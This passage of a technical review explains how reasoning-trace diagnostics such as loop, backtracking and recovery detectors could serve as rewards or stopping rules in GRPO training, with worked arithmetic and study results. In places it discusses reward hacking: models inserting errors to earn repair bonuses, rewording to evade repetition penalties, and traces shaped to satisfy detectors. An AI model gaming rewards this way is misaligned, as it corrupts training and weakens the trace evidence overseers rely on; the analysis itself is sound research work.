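# Using signals from reasoning traces as rewards and stopping rules in reinforcement learning

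## How a signal from the reasoning trace enters training

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. The trace often shows whether the work is going well. Sometimes the model enters a confusion cycle, returning repeatedly to the same doubt, claim or step without making progress. It can also make a productive recovery, in which it flags a mistake, fixes it and moves on. Researchers have built detectors that mark both patterns automatically. A trace diagnostic is any measurement of the trace meant to show how well the reasoning is going.

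If software can recognise that a model is going in circles, training could penalise the circling or cut the attempt short, and if software can recognise a recovery, training could reward it. *TRACES* (2026), a method that tags each reasoning step by type, found more loops in wrong traces than in right ones and suggests ending or redirecting generation when looping appears, though for models in use rather than in training. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), which labels 15,282 traces, comes closer to a training proposal by calling for objectives that reward calibrated, grounded reasoning and not just its surface form. A flat penalty on backtracking would probably be too crude, because it would discourage both the late, clustered backtracking that *The Shape of Overthinking* finds more common in wrong traces and the early, isolated repairs that it finds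 often accompany correct reasoning.

### The training loop and GRPO

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a repeating loop. The model receives a batch of problems and writes several complete attempts at each one. Each attempt, consisting of a reasoning trace and an answer, is called a rollout. An automatic checker then scores the rollouts, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running the submitted code. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable, and the adjusted model writes the next batch. In published measurements, generating rollouts takes about 70% to over 90% of the time in a training step when the update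 waits for all rollouts to finish. This is one reason ending hopeless rollouts early looks attractive.

The algorithm needs to know how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. This quantity is the advantage. An older method, PPO, trains a second network (the critic) to supply the expectation. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic and compares rollouts on the same question with one another. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

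Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in that rollout, and a negative one pushes it down. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy, but the advantage is the part that matters for trace rewards.

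When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, although generating it took as much compute as any other group. With right-or-wrong rewards and independent attempts, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem and G is the group size. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, the chance is about 43% with groups of eight, and in almost all of those groups every attempt is wrong. A large part of the appeal of a signal from the reasoning trace is that it could still give those rollouts different rewards.

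### What the final answer leaves out

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. Under GRPO with outcome rewards, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage. Suppose a model solves a problem in 4,000 tokens and spends 1,500 of them rechecking the same sum. The rechecking tokens get the same positive advantage as the step that solved the problem. In a failed rollout, a valid correction midway gets the same negative advantage as the later mistake that spoiled the answer. Some of this averages out over many rollouts, because useless steps appear in both successes and failures, but averaging is slow and noisy. It also doesn't correct flawed reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that outcome-only training can reinforce traces that are right for the wrong reasons.

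A process reward also scores the intermediate steps, usually with a separate network called a process reward model. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for GRPO. The reward model gives a score at the end of every step, and the algorithm normalises those scores across the whole group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward, so credit can vary within a single rollout. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −0.5 and +0.8, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 1.3, tokens in the second 0.3 and tokens in the third 0.8.

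There is experimental support for this when the step scores are good. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models of 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems and mixed the two kinds of reward:

R = α · R_out + (1 − α) · R_pv

Here R_out is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, R_pv measures how many of the steps are correct, and α sets the balance. Adding step verification raised first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems longer than any in pre-training, and the best plain mixture gave the outcome only 0.2 of the weight. But the problems were generated from known dependency graphs, so software could check every step against the truth. For ordinary problems, which have no such graph, a process reward model has to estimate whether a step is correct. Many trace diagnostics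 measure something further removed from correctness, such as a drop in the model's uncertainty or repetition, which may well come from careful double-checking.

### Four uses of a diagnostic

The most direct way to use a trace signal is to change the reward or the advantage. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to the outcome reward to speed or steer learning. In its simplest form, the total is the outcome reward plus a small coefficient times the trace score. *ERR+* (2026) does roughly this, adding a bonus for drops in the model's uncertainty as it reasons, but only when the final answer is correct. *RIPPLE* (2026), a method for coding agents, keeps the reward unchanged and reshapes the advantage on the tokens where an agent diagnoses and repairs an error. If all rollouts in a group have the same outcome, their advantages are zero and *RIPPLE* has nothing to reshape, whereas an added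 trace reward that differs between the rollouts would still produce an update.

A diagnostic can also be used to truncate a rollout before the model has finished. This saves generation time but also changes the training data. Gholipour and colleagues stress that every such method must specify how to treat an unfinished rollout. It might count as a failure or resume in a later step, or the calculation might exclude the unfinished part. They also note that truncation suits mathematics better than tasks where a late action decides the result, because an early wrong step in mathematics makes later success unlikely.

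Filtering comes after generation, when the algorithm selects which finished rollouts will update the model. Existing filters mostly use rewards. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups of rollouts whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more until the batch is full. PODS, another selection method, trains on the subset of rollouts with the most varied rewards and reached peak accuracy at least 1.7 times faster than standard GRPO. A trace diagnostic could be a further criterion, for instance for dropping correct rollouts that consist mostly of circling. Filtering doesn't save the compute used to generate the discarded rollouts.

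The last use is to stop the whole training run when a measurement over many rollouts looks wrong. I-PPO, which Gholipour and colleagues include in their survey, stops training based on a signal from held-out validation problems. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a check that could also be used this way, although it comes from simple simulated tasks and is used there to redesign the reward rather than stop training. The check raises a warning when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. The paper calls this an operational heuristic, not proof that the agent is exploiting the reward, and reports false alarms in some environments.

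Some papers use "early stopping" to mean truncating a single rollout, and others use it to mean halting the whole training run. Truncation can happen many times within one training step and affects what the model learns from each attempt. Halting happens at most once and determines which version of the model the developer keeps.

### How a bonus of 0.1 can direct an update

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, the size of a trace reward can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose four rollouts are all wrong and earn an outcome reward of 0, but one also earns a trace bonus of 0.1. The mean reward is then 0.025, and the population standard deviation is about 0.0433. The rollout with the bonus therefore gets an advantage of 0.075 / 0.0433 = +1.73, and the other three get −0.025 / 0.0433 = −0.58.

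For any bonus b, the deviation from the mean is 3b/4 and the standard deviation is √3·b/4, so b cancels and the ratio is always √3. A bonus of 0.001 gives the same result as 0.1, and so does a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

| Group of four | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, one bonus of 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All wrong, one bonus of 0.001 | 0.001, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
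| One correct, no bonus | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Two correct, bonus of 0.1 on a wrong one | 1, 1, 0.1, 0 | +1.00, +1.00, −0.89, −1.10 |
| All correct, one bonus of 0.1 | 1.1, 1, 1, 1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the mixed group, the bonus slightly adjusts a signal about correctness, as its designer presumably intended. In the all-wrong group, the bonus is the only signal, and training reinforces one wrong rollout as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct rollout in a group. In the all-correct group, training makes the three correct answers without the bonus less likely. The effect is stronger in larger groups, because a single bonus among G rollouts with otherwise equal rewards produces an advantage of √(G − 1), or about 2.6 in a group of eight.

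Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The general formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) then gives +1.5 and −0.5 for this example, and the bonus still cancels out. *Save Your Saturated Data* also derives how artificial zero-reward rollouts can inflate advantages, and warns that a larger advantage does not bring better performance. The arithmetic shows the direction and strength of the update, but whether the model improves depends on whether the rewarded behaviour was desirable.

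*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of language-model agents that earn a small reward for predictions at every step, proves the general result for all-wrong groups. The shaping reward's coefficient cancels as long as the spread in that reward outweighs the other differences within the group and the tiny constant in the denominator. Lowering the coefficient then gives no protection. Because only differences within the group count, a signal can also be lost. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an auxiliary factor vanishes when it multiplies every reward in a group equally.

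*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reviews several remedies from earlier work. One is to skip the division by the standard deviation, which keeps the advantages proportional to the bonus (+0.075 and −0.025 in the example). Another is to drop all-wrong groups. The filter must check outcomes to do this, because one that checks whether total rewards differ will keep an all-wrong group as soon as one rollout has a bonus. A third is to give the bonus only to correct answers, as *ERR+* does, which removes the problem from all-wrong groups but not from all-correct ones. *ERR+* also caps the total reward so that no single response dominates the group. Under plain GRPO, a cap helps mainly in mixed groups, since the size of the bonus cancels out in all-correct ones.

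### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping is much older than language models, and so is the worry that it changes what the learner is trying to do. In one early case a simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress toward a goal, learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It requires a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and it pays the learner for the change in potential at each step:

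F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count a little less. For a reasoning trace, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and Φ could be an estimate of the model's chance of reaching the right answer.

The shaping rewards telescope, because the potential added when the learner enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. For example, with γ = 1, a trace's potential might start at 0.2, rise to 0.6, fall to 0.3 after a mistake, return to 0.6 after a repair, and end at 0, as it must by definition. The rewards are then +0.4, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.6, which sum to −0.2. A trace that goes straight from 0.2 to 0.6 and then ends also totals −0.2, so the mistake and repair add nothing. A flat bonus of 0.1 per repair would have rewarded the detour, and a model could collect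 that bonus repeatedly by inserting errors and then fixing them.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the conditions under which the best policy (the best way of choosing the next step) stays the same. The potential must be fixed and bounded, and in tasks that end, the standard convention sets it to zero in every final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this last condition is needed because no further step follows to subtract the final potential. If a rule truncates a rollout at a potential of 0.6 and that value is not reset to zero, the model keeps a reward for having looked promising when the rule stopped it. It is also hard to keep the potential fixed, because a diagnostic that reads the model's own internal state changes as training changes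 the model. An extension covers potentials that change over time, provided the reward adds the new potential on arrival and subtracts the old one on departure.

In GRPO, all rollouts on a question start from the same text, so a correctly built shaping term adds the same total, −Φ of the starting state, to each of them, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Potential-based shaping therefore has no effect when each rollout receives one summed reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes a related observation about all trajectories that miss the goal, and drops the zero-potential condition, giving up the guarantee for faster learning. The alternative is to credit each step separately, but normalisation can then rescale the shaping rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* points out that a shaping term can have a bounded total and still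 dominate the advantages. The 1999 theorem covers rewards before normalisation, and it concerns the best possible policy, which a finite training run may never reach.

### Goodhart's law

Even a well-behaved reward formula depends on what the diagnostic measures. Goodhart's law says that a measurement that tracks something valuable tends to stop tracking it once people, or a training process, optimize hard for the measurement itself. For a trace diagnostic, this would mean that the score improves but the reasoning doesn't. For example, a model penalized for repetition could learn to repeat the same ideas in different words, and a detector that compares wording would score it the same as a model that had stopped repeating itself.

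Most diagnostics rest on correlations, which give limited protection against Goodharting. Nyandwi and colleagues warn that a behaviour may accompany correct answers because the model was already on the right track, in which case rewarding the behaviour may not produce more correct answers. Small bonuses have a separate problem, which comes from how GRPO rescales rewards and would remain even with a perfectly accurate detector. Goodharting could also harm oversight as well as accuracy, because overseers read traces to see what a model is doing, and a trace trained to satisfy a detector is weaker evidence of that.

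## Detecting confusion and recovery in a trace, and what they predict

GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem, so a trace diagnostic can guide training only if it separates better attempts from worse ones on that problem. Most evidence for existing detectors comes from an easier test, comparing correct and incorrect traces from many problems. Incorrect traces in that test contain more loops, late backtracking and expressions of doubt. But hard problems produce both wrong answers and traces with these features, and some of the differences shrink or disappear when researchers compare traces from the same problem.

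### Tagging each step by type

*TRACES* uses only the text of the trace, which it splits into steps at line breaks. A small classifier gives each step one of 13 labels, such as definition recall, exploration or verification. Its developers created the labels by asking GPT-4o-mini to name the kinds of step in 100 traces on mathematics problems, then merging the names that overlapped. Software can then count patterns in the sequence of labels. For example, repeated alternation between exploration and verification might count as a loop, and a long run of one label as stagnation. Wrong traces contain more loops, but they also tend to be longer, which leaves more room for loops.

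The labels also show when a model moves from building an answer to checking one. To find where the right answer first appears, the developers interrupted the model after every step and asked for its best answer so far. In traces that ended correctly, the right answer came within the first third of the steps on average. Restating the problem and recalling definitions were common before that point, while verification and final conclusions were common after it. *TRACES* follows the change with a running ratio:

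R = C / (C + E)

Here C is the number of constructive steps so far (restatements and definitions) and E is the number of evaluative steps (verifications and conclusions). After six constructive and two evaluative steps, R is 0.75. Six more evaluative steps lower it to 0.43. In a replay of finished traces, stopping when the ratio dropped saved 20–50% of tokens with comparable accuracy on standard benchmarks, though the trade-off was worse on harder problems. The developers derived the ratio from correct traces only. A drop shows that the model has started checking an answer, but that answer could just as well be wrong, and the model could keep rechecking it.

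### Warning signs before a loop

A detector that looks for repeated text can act only after the repetition has begun. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B looped on 29% of them, but on only 3% of the problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. Literal loops are therefore probably a small part of the confusion in ordinary mathematics training.

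LoopBench distinguishes numerical loops, in which a sequence of digits repeats, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. One open reasoning model produced statement loops on 45% of the problems, while no open model without reasoning training did so on more than 3%.

Duan and colleagues studied how statement loops begin by representing each sentence with the model's hidden state (its internal activity while writing the sentence) and sorting the sentences into 200 clusters. Before the text began to repeat word for word, the model was already cycling through the same clusters in different wordings. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became unusually frequent just before a loop.

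Duan and colleagues predict statement loops with a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control for catching a small but lasting shift. In its standard form, the method updates a running total after each observation:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The term xₜ is the latest warning score, k is an allowance for normal variation, and the alarm sounds when S passes a chosen limit. Suppose k is 0.5 and the limit is 1. Scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give totals of 0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so the alarm sounds at the fifth score. A single high score would not trigger it. In the LoopBench study, the detector monitors the shift in hidden states that accompanies a surge of reflective sentences, so it needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has during training. Duan and colleagues report that the detector predicts loops accurately across several models.

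Two of their observations complicate any reward based on such signals. First, statement loops often follow attempts at self-correction, such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try". A detector based only on wording could easily mistake this for the start of a recovery. Second, once a loop has started, the model's uncertainty about the next token falls almost to zero, because repeated text is easy to predict. A reward for falling token-level uncertainty would therefore encourage loops unless a further condition, such as a correct final answer, prevented it.

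### Bursts of backtracking

Most unproductive revision never becomes a literal loop. *The Shape of Overthinking* measures revision more broadly in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored how strongly each line of a trace backtracked. A line counts as a backtrack if its score reaches a threshold, and a backtrack that starts within 500 words of the previous one belongs to the same burst. For example, backtracks at words 2,000, 2,300, 2,700 and 9,000 form one burst of three and one isolated backtrack.

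The presence of backtracking in a trace is almost useless as a sign of failure. At moderate thresholds, 93–96% of correct traces on the 2024 problems had at least one backtrack, as did nearly all wrong ones. The first backtrack came earlier in correct traces, at a median of about 2,000 words compared with 3,000 in wrong ones. The two groups differed much more in how often backtracks clustered and whether they continued near the end. Correct traces averaged about 1.8 bursts of two or more backtracks, and wrong traces about 4.7. In the last twentieth of the trace, 4–5% of lines in correct traces backtracked, compared with 21–25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces from two other models and on two further benchmarks were also longer and had more bursts, although the difference was small on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All of these results rely on model-generated scores that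 were not checked against human labels.

Trace length alone provides much of the same information. On the 2024 problems, the median wrong trace was 14,898 words long and the median correct one was 5,752. Discarding traces longer than 10,000 words removed 39% of them and raised accuracy among the remaining traces from 73.2% to 82.9%. A filter based on bursts removed 47% and reached only 77.8%, but it beat an 8,000-word limit, which removed half the traces and left accuracy at 71.9%.

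A rule that cuts rollouts short has to judge them before they finish, and *The Shape of Overthinking* also tests a version of its detector that uses only the text so far. The paper presents this version as a large improvement on length limits at shallow depths, where a limit of 2,000 words gives an accuracy of just 10.0%. The comparison with no filter at all is much less favourable:

| Point of decision, 2024 problems | Traces flagged | Accuracy of the rest | Accuracy with no filter |
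|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 21.7% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| 5,000 words | 64.6% | 68.2% | 73.2% |
| 8,000 words | 42.7% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 12,000 words | 26.8% | 79.4% | 73.2% |

The first row implies that the traces the detector flagged at 2,000 words were correct about 72% of the time, nearly as often as those it kept. At 5,000 words, the flagged traces were correct more often than the kept ones. The detector became clearly useful only at 12,000 words, where a plain length limit reached 80.6%. Late bursts describe failed traces well, but on this evidence the early part of a trace does little to predict failure.

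### Which behaviours accompany correct answers

Nyandwi and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviours, including desirable ones. Their 15,282 traces come from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, run on six benchmarks. Eight of the models were trained to reason at length (the paper calls these thinking models), and the other seven served as comparisons. Some models handled only text, and others also took images. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each trace showed each of nine behaviours, including self-correction, hypothesis testing, expressed uncertainty, confidence calibration (the model's certainty matches the strength of its reasoning) and knowledge alignment (the model uses the right facts and methods for the subject).

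Their main measure, Behavioral Lift, is the difference in accuracy between traces with a behaviour b and traces without it:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Text-only models, for example, were correct in 71.3% of traces with self-correction and 58.9% of traces without it, a lift of 12.4 percentage points. A second measure concerns traces in which the judge found at least one of seven kinds of failure, such as an invalid inference or a misread question:

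Recovery Rate = P(correct | at least one failure detected)

To check the labels, Nyandwi and colleagues had three other models judge 600 of the traces. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.71–0.79 for expressed uncertainty, 0.53–0.82 for self-correction, 0.56–0.81 for calibration and 0.51–0.59 for hypothesis testing. People who checked 120 traces agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of decisions about six central behaviours.

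The study's main finding is that the behaviours more common in thinking models differ from those that accompany correct answers. On MATH-500, which consists of competition mathematics problems, 54.6% of thinking-model traces contained self-correction and 43.5% expressed uncertainty, compared with 12.5% and 8.1% for the comparison models. Calibration was about equally common in both groups, at 66.1% and 67.9%. Yet across all text-only traces, calibration had a lift of 79.6 points, compared with 1.0 for hypothesis testing and −13.9 for expressed uncertainty.

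Reinforcement learning may not cause this mismatch. Nyandwi and colleagues found the same pattern in early versions of OLMo-3, an open model, that had received supervised training but not yet reinforcement learning. The version trained on reasoning examples corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, compared with 1.0% for its ordinary counterpart.

Recovery depended on the task. On MATH-500, thinking models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with a detected failure, while the comparison models did so in 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the comparison models recovered more often, at 24.5% against 11.1%. Among all traces with failures, those with self-correction had a recovery rate 39 points higher than those without, a much larger difference than the overall lift.

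Recovery Rate can count a trace as a recovery even if the model never notices or repairs a mistake. One of the seven failures is the lucky guess, a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. The published rates imply that the comparison models recovered in roughly 13% of all their LogiQA2 traces, and the judge marked 11.8% of the same full set as lucky guesses. For thinking models on MATH-500, the figures are roughly 12% and 7.9%. A reward based on Recovery Rate could therefore reinforce many lucky guesses along with productive recovery.

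### A judge that knows the answer

GPT-4o received the correct answer together with each trace, which may have inflated the result for calibration. It marked 84.7% of correct text-only traces as calibrated, but only 0.6% of incorrect ones. By the paper's definition, a wrong trace can be well calibrated. For example, a model that follows a weak argument and ends with "I'm not sure, but my best guess is 12" has matched its confidence to its reasoning. About half of the thinking models' wrong text-only traces expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4o marked only 1.0% of them all as calibrated. The models may have voiced doubts and then committed too firmly to an answer. But because GPT-4o knew which answers were wrong, it could also have treated almost any remaining confidence as overconfidence.

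Some evidence suggests that the label reflects more than correctness. Among text-only traces, GPT-4o marked 95.9% of those with sound reasoning as calibrated, but only 3.4% of lucky guesses, which are also correct. Still, the same judge assigned both labels with the answer in view, so one overall impression of a trace could have shaped both. Agreement between judges would not reveal a bias that they share. Nyandwi and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 20% of the labels barely changed the ranking, but this tests only the effect of random mistakes, and they acknowledge that systematic bias remains possible. Relabelling the traces without showing the judge the answer would be a more direct test.

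The problem would carry over to training. A judge given the answer that almost never credits a wrong trace mostly duplicates the outcome reward. It would add little in groups where every rollout is wrong, and a single mistaken credit in such a group would still produce a full-sized advantage.

### Separating the attempt from the problem

Bulut (2026) raises a more general objection in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, arguing that any detector tested on a mix of easy and hard problems can score well by recognising which problem the model is working on, without detecting how the attempt is going.

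The usual score for these detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

A detector can have a high AUROC even if it can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones on the same problem. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. A detector that ignores the trace gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. There are 100 ways to pair a success with a failure. In 81 of them, the success comes from the easy problem and the failure from the hard one, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 18, both come from the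 same problem and tie, which counts as half. The detector ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

Bulut writes this as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

The weight λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem, which is 0.18 in the example. A detector that responds only to the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. When a dataset has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so the pooled score does not measure how well the detector distinguishes between attempts at the same problem.

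The effect is large in real data. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 public attempts by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, succeeded from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. For 92% of the problems, the prediction used only one other attempt. This method never uses the trace, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 published for detectors based on hidden states.

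Bulut also reconstructed one of those published detectors, which uses the hidden states of the first four tokens. On a public set of traces by a smaller DeepSeek model, it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the original 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. That score stayed at chance level at every point tested up to 512 tokens. A new detector that Bulut trained to ignore differences between problems did only slightly better, peaking at 0.556.

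These experiments don't refute the text detectors. Bulut's reconstruction uses hidden states from the first few hundred tokens, while bursts of backtracking develop over thousands of words. Bulut also cites earlier work in which correct and incorrect attempts diverge late, and doesn't claim that traces carry no information about the attempt. The objection does apply to how researchers have tested the text detectors. Each AIME burst average in *The Shape of Overthinking* combines the 30 problems from one year. A hard problem contributes many wrong traces and probably many bursts, so the averages alone can't show how much of the difference between correct and wrong traces comes from the attempts rather than the problems.

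For GRPO, the within-problem score is the one that matters, because a detector with a within-problem AUROC near 0.5 would add only noise to the advantages.

### What survives when the question is fixed

Nyandwi and colleagues did make a within-question comparison. They had Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, attempt 250 MATH-500 problems eight times each. For each question that had traces both with and without a behaviour, they compared the accuracy of the two groups, then averaged the differences across questions. The pooled column below covers all the text-only thinking models and benchmarks, so the two columns differ in models and benchmarks as well as in the control for difficulty.

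| Behaviour | Pooled lift, thinking models (points) | Same-question difference, Qwen3-4B-Thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | +79.1 | +59.6 |
| Confidence calibration | +76.2 | +30.5 |
| Self-correction | +16.5 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | +0.6 | +4.8 |
| Expressed uncertainty | −14.5 | +0.6 |

Calibration keeps a clear but much smaller advantage, and the judge still knew the answer. The result for expressed uncertainty suggests that doubt went with wrong answers mainly because hard questions produce both. Self-correction is more strongly associated with success when the question is fixed. A likely reason is that hard questions lead to more corrections and more wrong answers, which hides part of the association in the pooled figures. The self-correction result is the most encouraging of these for trace rewards, because it is closest to productive recovery and depends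 less on the judge's view of overall quality. The association was much weaker in the non-thinking version of the same model, at +7.8 points.

Even if correct attempts at a question contain more self-corrections than incorrect attempts at the same question, that doesn't show that training a model to correct itself more would make it more accurate. Some attempts may start with a better approach, which could both make mistakes easier to spot and lead to the right answer. Rewarding corrections would then add more phrases like "wait, let me fix that" without improving the approach.

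Nyandwi and colleagues also ran a small experiment that used prompts to change behaviour directly. One prompt asked Qwen3-4B-Thinking to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant field of knowledge and recognise missing information. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. Another prompt asked for doubt at every step, and accuracy fell to 80.2%. On a second mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 62.0% with the first prompt and fell to 46.3% with the second. On GPQA, neither change was statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but each prompt changed several things at once. On MATH-500, the first prompt raised the share of calibrated traces by only 3.4 points while cutting expressed uncertainty by 21.2, so the gain may have little to do with calibration. Prompting also doesn't change the model's weights, whereas training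 would keep pushing the model towards whatever the judge rewards.

Apparent moments of insight raise a similar question about cause. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), by Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, which Bulut cites, found that changes of strategy partway through a trace are rare and are associated with lower accuracy. Bulut tests whether a turning point in the trace gives the model something it could not get by starting again. Bulut cuts a trace at various points and has the model continue several times from each, with a fixed token budget. An apparent breakthrough is the first point from which at least three-quarters of the continuations succeed, provided the rate stays that high at the next point. Bulut then has the model start from scratch with the same total number of tokens.

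Two small models each worked on 89 problems, giving 178 model-problem pairs. Only one pair showed a large advantage from earlier reasoning that a fresh start with a moderate token budget could not match. Most of the other apparent breakthroughs came when the rest of the solution became short enough to fit in the budget. Earlier reasoning still helped, since continuing beat restarting in all nine cases where total tokens matched exactly, but it mostly let the model reach the same answers with fewer tokens. A reward for a dramatic turning point could therefore credit a sentence that just happened to come when little work was left.

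### What the researchers propose for training

*TRACES*, the LoopBench study and *The Shape of Overthinking* propose their detectors mainly for models already in use. *The Shape of Overthinking* suggests that a system could stop a flagged trace, decline to answer, try again or pass the problem elsewhere. Using any of these detectors in training would be new, and the model could then adapt to the detector.

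Nyandwi and colleagues come closest to proposing a training objective. They recommend rewarding claims based on evidence in the question, appropriate methods, recognition of missing information and confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning. They advise against rewarding length, backtracking or expressions of uncertainty for their own sake. They also propose using Behavioral Lift to check whether other people's process rewards favour behaviours that accompany success. The within-question version would suit GRPO better. They describe controlled training experiments as the natural next step.

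*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific candidate for what to reward. It adapts a theory that mathematics education researcher Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. Each sentence of a trace gets one of eight labels: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor or answer. "Monitor" covers remarks about how the work is going, such as noticing that an approach has become messy. GPT-5 labelled 410,991 sentences from 15 models, after its labels matched human labels on 86% of a test set.

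In their results, correct solutions more often moved to monitoring or renewed analysis after exploring, while incorrect ones tended to continue calculating or stop too early. A reward for the transition seen in correct solutions would target what the model does after it becomes uncertain, which is closer to productive recovery than a count of doubtful words. But the finding is a correlation across 100 problems and would need the same within-problem test as the others.

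Li and colleagues also examined methods that shorten models' reasoning. These methods disproportionately removed evaluation steps and the feedback loops around them, so a penalty meant to discourage circling could also remove the checks a model uses to find its mistakes.

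## Stopping a rollout when its reasoning stalls

A training system can end a rollout that contains a confusion cycle instead of penalising the cycle. Three methods published in 2025 and 2026, T3, ESPO and Precog-RM, differ in the signal that triggers the stop and in the reward they assign to the unfinished rollout.

### The belief trap

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces T3 for tasks in which a model must question an environment to find a hidden answer. The paper illustrates how reasoning can stall with a puzzle about a man who watches the execution of someone who looks exactly like him. The model asks whether the executed man was an identical twin, and the answer is yes. It then asks the same thing in different words and gets another yes, which uses up a turn without ruling anything out.

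They describe what the model knows at each turn as a belief b, which gives every possible answer a probability. The distance from a solution is

Ψ(b) = −log b(s*)

where s* is the true answer. If the model gives the truth a probability of 0.1, Ψ is 2.30. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at certainty it is 0.

A perfect reasoner would update this belief by Bayes' rule after every reply. Language models make errors in these updates, and Zou and colleagues assume that the errors grow as the belief moves away from the truth. They prove that beyond some value of Ψ, the error in each update is, on average, at least as large as what the model learns from the reply, so Ψ stops falling. The belief-trap region is the set of beliefs for which this holds. It is absorbing by definition, meaning a model that enters it stays there.

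Zou and colleagues tested the assumption on more than 150,000 belief updates from Qwen models on one task, and found that the errors grew with distance from the truth. But they chose where to start the fit by looking for large errors, which makes such a pattern easier to find.

### How a bad ending can reverse early credit

The trap matters for training because of how PPO assigns credit. PPO's critic estimates the chance of success after each step, and the advantage of a step adds up the changes in that estimate from then on:

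Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + γ·Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

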